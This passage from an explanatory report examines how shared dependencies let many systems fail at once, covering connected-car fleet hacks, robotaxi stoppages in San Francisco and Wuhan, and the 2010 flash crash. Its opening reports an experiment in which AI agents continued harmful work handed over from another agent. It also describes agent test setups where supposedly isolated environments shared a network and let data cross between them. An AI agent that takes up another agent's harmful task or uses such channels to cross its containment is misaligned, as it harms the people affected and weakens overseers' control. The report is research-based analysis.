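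Even rare harmful behaviour can therefore matter in a large population. If one agent in 10,000 starts something harmful, about three in a population of 30,000 will do so, and many others could continue what each one started. But the experiment doesn't show that this would happen. The researchers presented the harmful work as already under way and told the agent to continue, which may be more persuasive than a message from an unknown agent. They also tested only one handover at a time, so they couldn't see whether the behaviour would keep spreading.

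Wu and colleagues then looked for unplanned channels in 14 publicly documented setups for testing agents. In one setup, two supposedly separate environments joined the same network by default, and the researchers could send data from one to the other. The same kind of transfer failed in another setup, which gave each environment its own network. In the first setup, disconnecting the receiving environment from the network also blocked the transfer, and programs inside it could still run.

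## How could disabled connected cars block a city?

An attacker who stopped enough internet-connected cars at the same moment could cut a city's streets into disconnected pieces. Estimates of how many cars this would take come from simulations and percolation theory, not from experience. To stop that many at once, the attacker would need a weakness that the cars all share.

### Why a whole fleet can share a weakness

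A carmaker installs much the same software in every car of a model, and often in several models. It can update that software over the mobile phone network. It also runs central servers that connect cars to their owners' phones. When an owner taps "unlock" in an app, the request goes to the carmaker's server, which sends a command to the car.

This is useful because a maker can repair a fault in a million cars without anyone visiting a garage. But every copy of the software has the same flaws, and someone who takes over a central server may be able to send commands to every car that obeys it. Vivek (2020) recalls in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* that Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said in 2017 that fleet-wide hacks were one of the greatest threats to connected vehicles.

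Cars from different makers can also share weaknesses. Several makers often buy the same chips, so an attack on one model may also work on another, according to gHale (2026) in *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot*. Newer cars are also adopting operating systems like those on ordinary computers, which makes them more dependent on shared software. A flaw in these systems isn't necessarily dangerous in a car, because carmakers restrict what the software can do. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) therefore sets out to test which known flaws an attacker could still exploit in a vehicle.

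Many of the flaws that researchers report are outside the car. A team at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 flaws in automotive software from 2022 to 2024. McRae (2026) reports in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that more than a third were in external apps, websites and cloud services, a share that had nearly tripled since the previous decade. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) found that 321 flaws in a different collection, or 49.5%, were outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms. These counts partly reflect where researchers choose to look, and a reported flaw does not mean that a break-in occurred. But a flaw in a server matters more here than one in a single car, because one server may control a whole fleet.

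### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely take control of a Jeep Cherokee, including its steering, brakes and accelerator. Many other cars had the same type of radio and the same flaws. Jeep's maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, from Ram pickup trucks to the Dodge Viper sports car, according to the American road safety regulator NHTSA (2015). The regulator had no reports of crashes or injuries.

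On 22 July, two days after the regulator received the researchers' report, the mobile network provider blocked the long-distance connection that the attack needed. This protected all the affected cars on its network at once, without any action by their owners. But the flaws stayed in each car until someone installed a software update, which Fiat Chrysler sent to owners on a USB drive. Sharing one mobile network had helped to expose the cars together, but it also let the provider block the attack in one place.

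Harman, which made the radios, also supplied similar ones to other carmakers, so the regulator checked whether their cars were vulnerable too. Fortune (2016) reported that the regulator found only Fiat Chrysler's were. Audi and Bentley had added several layers of security and divided up the communication channels inside their cars. Sharing a supplier therefore didn't make all the carmakers vulnerable, because some had put barriers around the radios.

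Srijita Basu, one of the Gothenburg researchers, similarly advises carmakers to keep the systems that control the vehicle strictly separate from entertainment and other connected systems. According to gHale, the new study found that weaknesses like the Jeep's were still appearing nearly a decade later.

### Flaws in carmakers' online services

In November 2024 the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Starlink, Subaru's online service for connected cars. It gave them access to all vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan, according to *Subaru Starlink flaw allowed experts to remotely hack cars* (Paganini, 2025). They could unlock a car, start its engine and see where it had been. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Curry's report, SecurityWeek says. This was much faster than the Jeep repair because the flaw was in Subaru's own service, so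 nobody had to update any cars.

In 2023 Curry and six other researchers disclosed similar flaws that exposed cars from 16 makers to data leaks and remote control. They also found a flaw in Sirius XM's connected-car service that put several brands at risk. That case is closer to the one of AI agents that rely on shared suppliers. In early 2026 two researchers got into the servers of two carmakers and could open the doors and start the engines of any of their connected cars in several regions of the world. Those flaws have also been fixed, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*.

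None of this establishes that an attacker could use such a service to stop traffic. Drivers use remote starting to warm up a parked car, which is very different from halting a moving one. Some flaws affect whether a car can drive but can't be used against a whole fleet at once. For example, at least 2.2 million cars of several brands have a dealer-installed anti-theft device with a flaw that let thieves disable the engine, according to UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* (2026). But the attack works over Bluetooth, so a thief has to be near each car. The device's seller released a fix in July 2026. Of the flaws described here, only the Jeep flaw clearly combined control over driving with a long-distance connection to a large fleet.

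### How stopped cars close a road

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues assumed that an attack had succeeded and asked what would happen to traffic. Most of them were physicists at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They stressed that they weren't cybersecurity experts and made no claim about how likely such an attack was.

In *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, Thomas explains that the researchers first simulated a single road with several lanes. Each car followed standard rules for changing speed and switching lanes in response to the cars around it. Some cars then stopped suddenly, becoming obstacles. The researchers varied the amount of traffic and the fraction of cars that stopped.

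Traffic came to a halt in two ways. In *clogging*, the stopped cars leave a gap, but other cars can't manoeuvre through it. For instance, a driver stuck behind a stopped car may have no room to merge into the next lane in heavy traffic. In *percolation*, the stopped cars reach across all the lanes and leave no gap. Clogging depends on how heavy the traffic is and how people drive, but percolation depends only on where the stopped cars are, so the team could estimate its probability with a formula instead of simulating every street.

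The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Divide the road into short stretches, and suppose that cars stop at random places in each lane:

Chance that the road is blocked = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ

If p is the chance that a given lane has a stopped car in a given stretch of road, then all n lanes of that stretch are blocked with probability pⁿ. One blocked stretch is enough to close the road, so a road with m stretches stays open with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ and closes with probability 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. Closure is therefore less likely on a road with more lanes and more likely on a longer one.

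The paper gives the example of a two-lane road with 6 disabled cars per kilometre in each lane. The chance of a blockage is about 60%, even though the stopped cars in each lane are about 170 metres apart on average. The road closes if two of them stop nearly side by side anywhere along it, though most of the cars block nothing by themselves.

The team also checked its model against real traffic data. This is useful because real cars bunch up behind traffic lights and slow drivers, while the formula places them at random. But ordinary traffic data can't show how people would drive after an attack.

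### How a street network comes apart

A single closed road matters little if drivers can go around it, so Vivek and colleagues applied the road model to the street map of Manhattan, for which plenty of traffic data was available. The number of disabled cars determines how likely each street is to close. The researchers then removed the closed streets from the map to see which parts of the city drivers could still travel between.

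The first closures only lengthen journeys. As more streets close, the remaining detours depend on fewer streets, until a few more closures cut the network into pieces. Mathematicians have proved that on an infinite square grid, where each street closes at random with the same probability, this happens when half the streets are closed. A real city is finite and irregular, so the change is less abrupt, but it's still much sharper than the steady rise in the number of stopped cars.

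Manhattan's road network fragmented at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre per lane. That is about 20% of all cars at rush hour, according to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), and about 30% at midday, according to Thomas. The midday share is higher because fewer cars are on the road. Drivers might still inch around a few blocks, but nobody could cross the city.

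Emergency vehicles would be unable to get through quickly well before that. Stopping 10% of cars at rush hour, or 20% in moderate daytime traffic, would be enough to delay them. An ambulance that has to take a long detour through crawling traffic may reach a patient too late, even if the street network is still connected.

These are large numbers of cars for one attack to stop. If 40% of the cars on the road were connected, the attacker would have to stop half of them to reach the rush-hour threshold. Jesse Silverberg, who co-wrote the paper, admitted to Thomas that the midday figure would be hard to reach, but added that just a few manufacturers make many of the city's cars. Even so, a flaw at one maker would probably affect too few cars to split the network, unless that maker had built an unusually large share of them. A flaw in something that several makers share could affect more.

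### Would real traffic behave like this?

The paper describes its figure as an upper bound, so a real attack might need fewer cars. Its model leaves out several things that would make the blockage worse. It treats each street as either open or blocked, so it ignores the queues that spill from blocked streets into open ones. It also ignores panic, and people who get out of their cars and walk in the road. The model stops cars at random, whereas an attacker might be able to choose which ones to stop.

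Other simplifications have the opposite effect, so "upper bound" is too strong a term for the real world. In the model, all the cars stop at once. In practice, some would be parked or out of signal, and the rest might stop over minutes or hours. That would give other drivers time to stay away and the carmaker time to shut off the connection, as the mobile provider did for the Jeeps.

The model also leaves out what drivers could do to clear the road. A driver whose engine cuts out can often steer to the kerb before the car stops rolling, and a few people can sometimes push it out of the way. Other drivers can squeeze past on the pavement. A car is harder to move if it has no driver on board or its brakes have locked.

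The model also leaves out towing. This hardly matters in the first few minutes, the period the model covers, but it matters a great deal by the end of the day. Towing would be slow at first because the trucks would have to use the same blocked streets.

Random placement is a fair approximation for a popular brand of private car, whose owners live all over a city. It is less accurate for a taxi fleet, whose cars gather where there are passengers, as the real robotaxi stoppages show. This bunching can make the disruption to a city better or worse, because cars that stop near each other are more likely to block their street but leave more of the other streets clear.

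So 13 cars per kilometre per lane is a reasonable estimate of the density at which random stoppages would break up Manhattan's street network, at least briefly. How long the city stayed blocked would depend mostly on how people responded, which the model doesn't cover.

### Slowdowns below the threshold

Disabled cars can severely slow a city's traffic without splitting its road network into disconnected pieces. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues followed up the Manhattan study in *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles* by simulating moving traffic on grids of one-lane roads. Shortly after the attack, queues from the blocked roads spread to neighbouring ones and slowed traffic across the grid. The slowdown depended on the number of disabled cars, the size of the grid and the time since the attack. If the blockages lasted long enough, even a small fraction of disabled cars caused serious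 gridlock.

Vivek examined this spread on a grid of 80 roads, each 200 metres long with room for 25 cars. Vehicles kept entering the grid on random routes. The chance that a vehicle's route was blocked closely followed a formula much like the one for lanes:

Chance that a route is blocked = 1 − (1 − R/T)ᴮ

R is the number of roads in an average route, T is the number of roads in the grid, and B is the number of blocked roads. In the simulation, an average route used 5 of the 80 roads, so at first one blocked road affected about 6% of routes, and 40 blocked roads affected about 90%. The jam cascades because B grows. Vehicles that can't get through join the queue, and every 25 of them fill another road, which blocks more routes and adds more vehicles to the queue. Even one blocked road eventually led to a jam that filled the whole grid.

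That result can't be taken literally, because lorries break down in cities every day without bringing traffic to a standstill. The simulated cars kept to their routes and joined the jam, while real drivers turn off, go home or take the train. The simulation still shows why it is important to clear the first blockages quickly, since a jam gets harder to clear as it grows.

Vivek and Charles Harry studied Washington, DC, and also found that a partial disruption could do a lot of harm. They combined census and mobile phone data on commuters' routes with a map of the roads. Robinson (2023) reports in *When Hackers Target Road Infrastructure* that an attack far too small to make half of all routes inaccessible could still turn an hour's commute into several hours.

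If delays grow with time, early warning is valuable. Vivek proposed combining data on traffic speeds, accidents and social media posts to detect an attack while it is still developing. In a first trial, Vivek used one day of speed data from Boston to measure the ordinary pattern, which peaked around rush hour and fell at night. A sudden slowdown in many places outside that pattern could alert the city and the carmakers. The trial included no attack, so it doesn't show how quickly the method would detect one or how often it would raise a false alarm. In *Urban road network vulnerability and resilience to large-scale attacks*, Vivek and Conner (2021) extended the work on detecting and limiting these cascades.

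### Dividing cars among separate networks

The 2019 team's main advice was to divide connected cars among separate digital networks so that nobody could reach too many cars through a single network. Vivek and colleagues discuss using 20 networks. If these were equal in size and truly separate, a break-in at one would reach only 5% of connected cars, well below the 10% of all cars that would have to be disabled to hold up emergency vehicles at rush hour. To reach more cars, an attacker would have to break into several networks at about the same time.

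Dividing connected cars into separate groups, so that one attack stops fewer of them, can keep most streets open even if it doesn't prevent the attack. On a road with two or more lanes, cars have to stop in every lane at the same spot to block it completely, so halving the number of stopped cars cuts the chance of a blockage at any one spot by more than half.

Which cars share a network also matters. If each network served one district, a break-in could still stop nearly every connected car there. Skanda Vivek, the paper's lead author, therefore also suggested making sure that attackers can't stop neighbouring cars at the same time, according to Georgia Tech. Mixing the networks across the city would do this, because most cars around a stopped one would belong to other networks.

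The networks have to be separate in practice, because if all 20 accepted the same administrator's password or got their updates from the same server, an attacker who compromised that password or server could reach every network. If the networks run the same software, an attacker may be able to use one flaw against each of them, although having to repeat the attack would give defenders more time to respond. Dividing the fleet among networks also doesn't remove the flaws that the cars have in common. The barriers inside the Audis and Bentleys served a different purpose, which was to keep someone who got into the radio away from the brakes. A fleet with both kinds of barrier would be harder to stop than a fleet with only one kind.

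## What happened when robotaxi fleets stopped at once?

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have twice stopped in large numbers on city streets because they all depended on something that failed. In San Francisco in December 2025, cars run by Alphabet's Waymo stood waiting for remote staff who had more requests than they could answer. In Wuhan in March 2026, at least 100 cars run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic, probably because they had lost contact with its servers. Nobody has reported either event as an attack.

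### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark along major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a human assistant a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the jams.

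Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. That is plausible, since police had to direct traffic and the city advised people to stay home. But the company has an interest in saying so, and it reported how many signals its cars passed but not how many times they got stuck.

City officials told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. Most of the others must have moved off without a visit, but Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, so the 1,500 may include brief pauses as well as long blockages.

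At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Police and firefighters also had trouble reaching the people at Waymo who could have moved the cars, because the surge in requests slowed the company's emergency hotline too. In one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond.

### The queue for human help

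Cars in a robotaxi fleet rely on the same remote assistants, and companies staff that role for an ordinary day. A simple calculation shows how far the assistants can fall behind when many cars need help at once. Waymo would not tell the hearing how many cars it has for each remote assistant, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose 1,500 cars share 20 assistants, who each take one minute to answer a request. Together they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If each car normally sends one every two hours, the fleet sends 750 an hour, and the assistants have time to spare.

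Suppose that in a blackout each car drives for only 25 minutes before it needs another answer. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 3,600 requests an hour, three times what the staff can handle. Instead, the queue grows until so few cars are still driving that requests fall to 1,200 an hour. Then 500 cars are moving and 1,000 are standing still, and each car waits about 50 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give.

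The operator could nearly clear this queue by tripling its staff, or by changing the software so that cars send a third as many requests. The software change is cheaper and works at any hour. Waymo chose this approach and began sending all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with less delay. But a human now checks fewer of the cars' decisions, so a mistake in the software is more likely to go unnoticed.

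The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Before Waymo published its explanation, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the blackout might have cut the wireless connection, or that the cars might have rejected whatever the assistants proposed. He also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, a weakness seen elsewhere in the industry. Waymo's account of a backlog fits this last suggestion best, and the company told the hearing that it had since set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

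Photographs from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If one car is blocking five others, an assistant who responds to those five first can't get them moving. Smith points out that this is hard to fix if the operator's system treats each car as independent.

### A stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in the central Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

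In a statement issued within hours, the police reported no injuries, gave a system failure as the likely cause and said they were still investigating. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper, not from the police statement, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

Passenger Lu Guanggu was on an elevated section of a ring road when the car stopped, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). About half an hour later, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the fast traffic, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*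 (凤凰网, 2026). As in San Francisco, there was too little human help when many cars needed it at the same time.

Chinese media soon offered a fuller explanation, that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software. This opinion came before any investigation had finished. By July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was presenting the lost connection as fact, without naming a source. It put the number of cars at 80 to 100 and reported several rear-end collisions.

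A lost connection is still the most likely explanation. Lu said the car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. If so, the car could still drive and had been waiting for contact with someone or something outside it. Separate sensor or motor faults would also be unlikely to strike so many cars in one evening. But a server could have failed while the network kept working, and the passengers' accounts aren't enough to distinguish that from a network failure.

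Baidu could settle the question, but by early September it had published neither the cause nor its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In August, the company updated the risk notice that passengers accept when they book a ride. The notice lists network failures, lost communications, power cuts and hacking among the known risks, but does not explain what went wrong in March.

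Apollo Go cars had failed together in Wuhan before. FintecDaily also reports that several stalled and held up traffic in July 2024, and that a map fault suspended the service that August.

### Suspension and return

Baidu stopped taking bookings across Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The pause reportedly prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new trials or expanding to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the pause, but reported in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* that the authorities had ordered local governments to carry out safety inspections.

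Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were running normally. The failure was limited to Baidu, but the pause on permits reportedly applied to all of them. A company that shares no software or servers with its competitors can still lose business when one of them fails, because they share a regulator and a public reputation.

The pause lasted about three months. By late July, China was again allowing new robotaxis in some cities, and the developer Momenta received one of the first permits for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

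Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads and less traffic. Passengers in one district completed trips, while others waited a long time without any car accepting their booking. Keeping to these districts limits the harm another stoppage could do, since a car that stops on a quiet suburban road blocks fewer people than one on a ring road, but it doesn't show that Baidu has removed the cause.

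### Safe for one car, dangerous for a hundred

A minimal risk condition, such as a stop, is usually sensible for a single car in trouble. A car that has lost its connection or can't interpret a junction may hit someone if it drives on. If it stops, other drivers can go round it, an assistant can look at the problem, and a crew can come if necessary.

All of this help depends on most other cars still working. When a hundred cars stop together, they queue for an assistant, another stopped car may block the way round, and the crews have to drive through the resulting jam. Each car may have made the safest choice for itself, but the result can be more dangerous than if some had driven slowly on to the next side street.

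Suppose a city has five recovery crews, and each needs half an hour to reach a stopped car and move it. If 100 cars stop on 100 different days, each blocks a road for half an hour, or 50 hours in total. If all 100 stop at once, the crews need ten hours to clear them. The average blockage then lasts a little over five hours, and the total is 525 hours, more than ten times as long. In practice, operators can restart many cars remotely, which shortens the delay, but heavy traffic would slow the crews.

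Where a car stops also makes a large difference. Zhu said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic lanes. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum requirement, so that not every stop qualifies.

A robotaxi's reliance on remote help affects how regulators classify it. Under the usual scale, a level 3 system may rely on a human to take over when it reaches its limits, while a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith says a car that pauses in a busy lane to wait for remote help, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs in level 3. On that view, some cars that operators describe as fully driverless still rely on a human as a last resort, and hundreds of other cars rely on the same person.

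A stricter definition would help with cars that stop in the wrong place, but not with the problem of many cars stopping at once. A hundred cars that pull over properly still need a hundred free roadside spaces, and an elevated road may have none. Smith therefore also wants operators and local officials to plan together for emergencies in which communications fail and there are too few remote assistants and recovery crews.

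### China's rule on remote help

China was already writing a national safety standard for automated driving when the Wuhan cars stopped. Under a February 2026 draft, if the human driver of a level 3 car ignores a request to take over, the system must carry out a "minimal risk strategy", which can include moving the car out of the way of traffic before stopping, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

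The version that officials completed in June addressed the weakness that Wuhan seemed to have exposed. It allowed remote assistance but did not let the automated system depend on it for driving, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. If the connection became unreliable or the remote help failed, the car had to handle the situation with its own equipment, for instance by making a safe stop.

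The authorities issued the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that it is legally binding and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode.

A rule like this removes one shared dependency, because cars no longer need the cloud to finish a manoeuvre. But it may not prevent a mass stoppage. The June requirements that 王 describes apply to each car individually, and a safe stop satisfies them. If a hundred cars lose their connection and stop safely, they could all comply with the rule and still block the road. It would help more if cars could finish the trip, or at least leave the main road, without a connection.

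Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required operators of driverless test vehicles to send someone to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide to the rules. By default, operators must also have one remote safety officer for each car, though the city can approve one for every three. At that ratio, only a third of the cars could get remote help at once. Employing this many officers removes much of the saving from having no driver, and they can do little if the connection fails, because then none of them can reach any of the cars. The 15-minute rule would still apply, but an operator with enough staff to meet it for one car could hardly meet it for a hundred at once.

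### Two smaller stoppages

Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when dozens of its cars stalled in the gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). The cars failed together because they were in the same jam, not because of a faulty server or an overworked assistant. In this small cascade, the longer the jam lasted, the more cars ran down their batteries, and each dead car made the jam harder to clear. Ordinary drivers were stuck in the same traffic.

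On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets around the San Francisco Bay. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It suspended the service at about 11 a.m., after cars had stalled on flooded streets, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Press reports described at least two stranded cars, compared with more than 1,500 that stalled in the blackout. Fewer cars on the road probably helped, but the events were too different for the comparison to show how much. Unlike the storm, the substation fire came without warning.

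### The crash record measures something else

Operators defend robotaxis by pointing to their safety on the road. Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as human drivers', according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). These are the companies' own claims, and Baidu's figure is hard to interpret without knowing which crashes it counted and which drivers it compared against.

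Even if the claims are accurate, we can't learn much from them about mass stoppages. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. A car that stands in a junction for an hour adds no distance and usually no crash, so it usually doesn't change the rate. The 40-minute delay to the ambulance isn't counted either. The rear-end collisions in Wuhan might be, but a few of them would hardly change an average over hundreds of millions of kilometres.

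Robotaxis could therefore crash much less often than human drivers and still fail together in a way that human drivers don't. Human drivers also got stuck in San Francisco's blackout, but each could decide when to cross a junction without waiting for a shared office to answer. If robotaxis prevent many serious crashes, that benefit could easily outweigh an occasional stoppage like this one. The balance would change if a stoppage lasted much longer, or happened during an earthquake or a large fire, when many more people need ambulances. It would also change as robotaxis replaced more of the city's other cars.

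The crash record is open to dispute. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered work zones, and the regulator called this "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States. When a human driver misreads a work zone, the authorities can deal with that driver alone, but here the whole fleet had to leave the freeway.

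### What the accidents imply about attacks

The fire and the backlog are enough to explain what happened in San Francisco. The evidence that Wuhan was an accident is weaker, because it rests on an early police statement and Baidu has not published a cause, but no public evidence points to an intruder. The deliberate wrongdoing that 王 describes came afterwards, when paid accounts spread false information about Baidu online and the company reported it to the police.

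Like other accidents, these two are better evidence of the harm an attack could do than of how likely one is. They show that many robotaxis can stop within one evening, that some stop in traffic lanes, and that both operators were slow to respond. They also show that a stoppage can hurt a city with far fewer stopped cars than it would take to break up the road network, the outcome in the Manhattan simulations. Apollo Go's service area in Wuhan covered about 3,000 square kilometres, so 100 stopped cars averaged one per 30 square kilometres, but they caused trouble because some were on ring roads.

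The accidents don't show how hard it would be to cause such a stoppage on purpose or how long it would last. A server that fails by itself may still be well protected against intruders. Waymo could tell its cars to park because it still controlled them and trusted its connection to them. An operator that suspected an intruder might have to shut down that connection, and any car that needed it to move would be stuck until someone came to fetch it.

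## How have trading algorithms turned one shock into a market crash?

Trading algorithms can turn a shock into a crash when many of them stop buying, or start selling, at the same moment. On 6 May 2010, this helped push American share prices down by 5–6% in under five minutes, though prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Markets can also fall because many funds own the same shares, as in August 2007, or because many traders react to the same false message, as in April 2013.

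### Liquidity and the firms that supply it

A market is *liquid* if people can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive in the same second, so *market makers* trade with both. They offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. Computers now do most of this work, and the fastest firms, called *high-frequency traders*, may keep what they buy for only a few seconds. Market makers don't want to hold much, because the price could fall before a buyer turns up. In many electronic markets, these firms also have no duty to keep trading. Everyone who wants to sell therefore depends on a shared supply of liquidity that these firms can withdraw instantly.

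### The flash crash of 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini's price usually changes before the prices of the shares themselves.

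In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) recalled that bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect its large portfolio of shares against a further fall. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' description of the selling algorithm, which aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

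This rule has the weakness that it increases selling when trading volume rises, even if nobody new has come to buy. If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm tries to sell 2,700 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, it tries to sell 5,400.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds those shares and trades like a share. This spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures and SPY each fell by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

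The high-frequency traders had by now bought about as much as they were willing to hold, and they traded largely with each other. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. Trading volume was very high, but hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought.

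By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, sales of only 1,100 contracts had just pushed the price down 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second.

The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise, even though the fund company's algorithm was still selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly while prices were rising. So the size of the order can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

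The worst disruption to many individual shares came later. Trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and how much more risk the firm could take. Some firms returned but offered worse prices, and others stayed out for the rest of the afternoon. Each pause was a reasonable precaution for one firm, as stopping is for one robotaxi, but together the pauses removed the buyers everyone was counting on.

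Sell orders from ordinary investors kept arriving, many of them automatic instructions to sell if a share fell below a set price. With no serious buyers left, some of these orders were matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers never expected anyone to accept. The consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

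By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had been before the fall.

### The argument about the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour during the crash. They used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the accounts on each side, to sort over 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how much they held. Sixteen accounts counted as high-frequency traders, and these made up about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash.

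These accounts traded during the crash much as they had on the days before, tending to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling, second by second. They also kept to their usual limits, never holding more than about 4,000 contracts in total. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Even at their limits, the two groups together could have taken less than a fifth of that. Arbitrageurs and other short-term traders took most of the rest, which is how the selling reached the stock market.

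The study therefore doesn't support the idea that high-frequency traders panicked, but it doesn't rule out that they made the crash worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell much further as they did so. An algorithm can make a crash worse by trading the way it does every day. The study also isn't independent support for the official account, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of it and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

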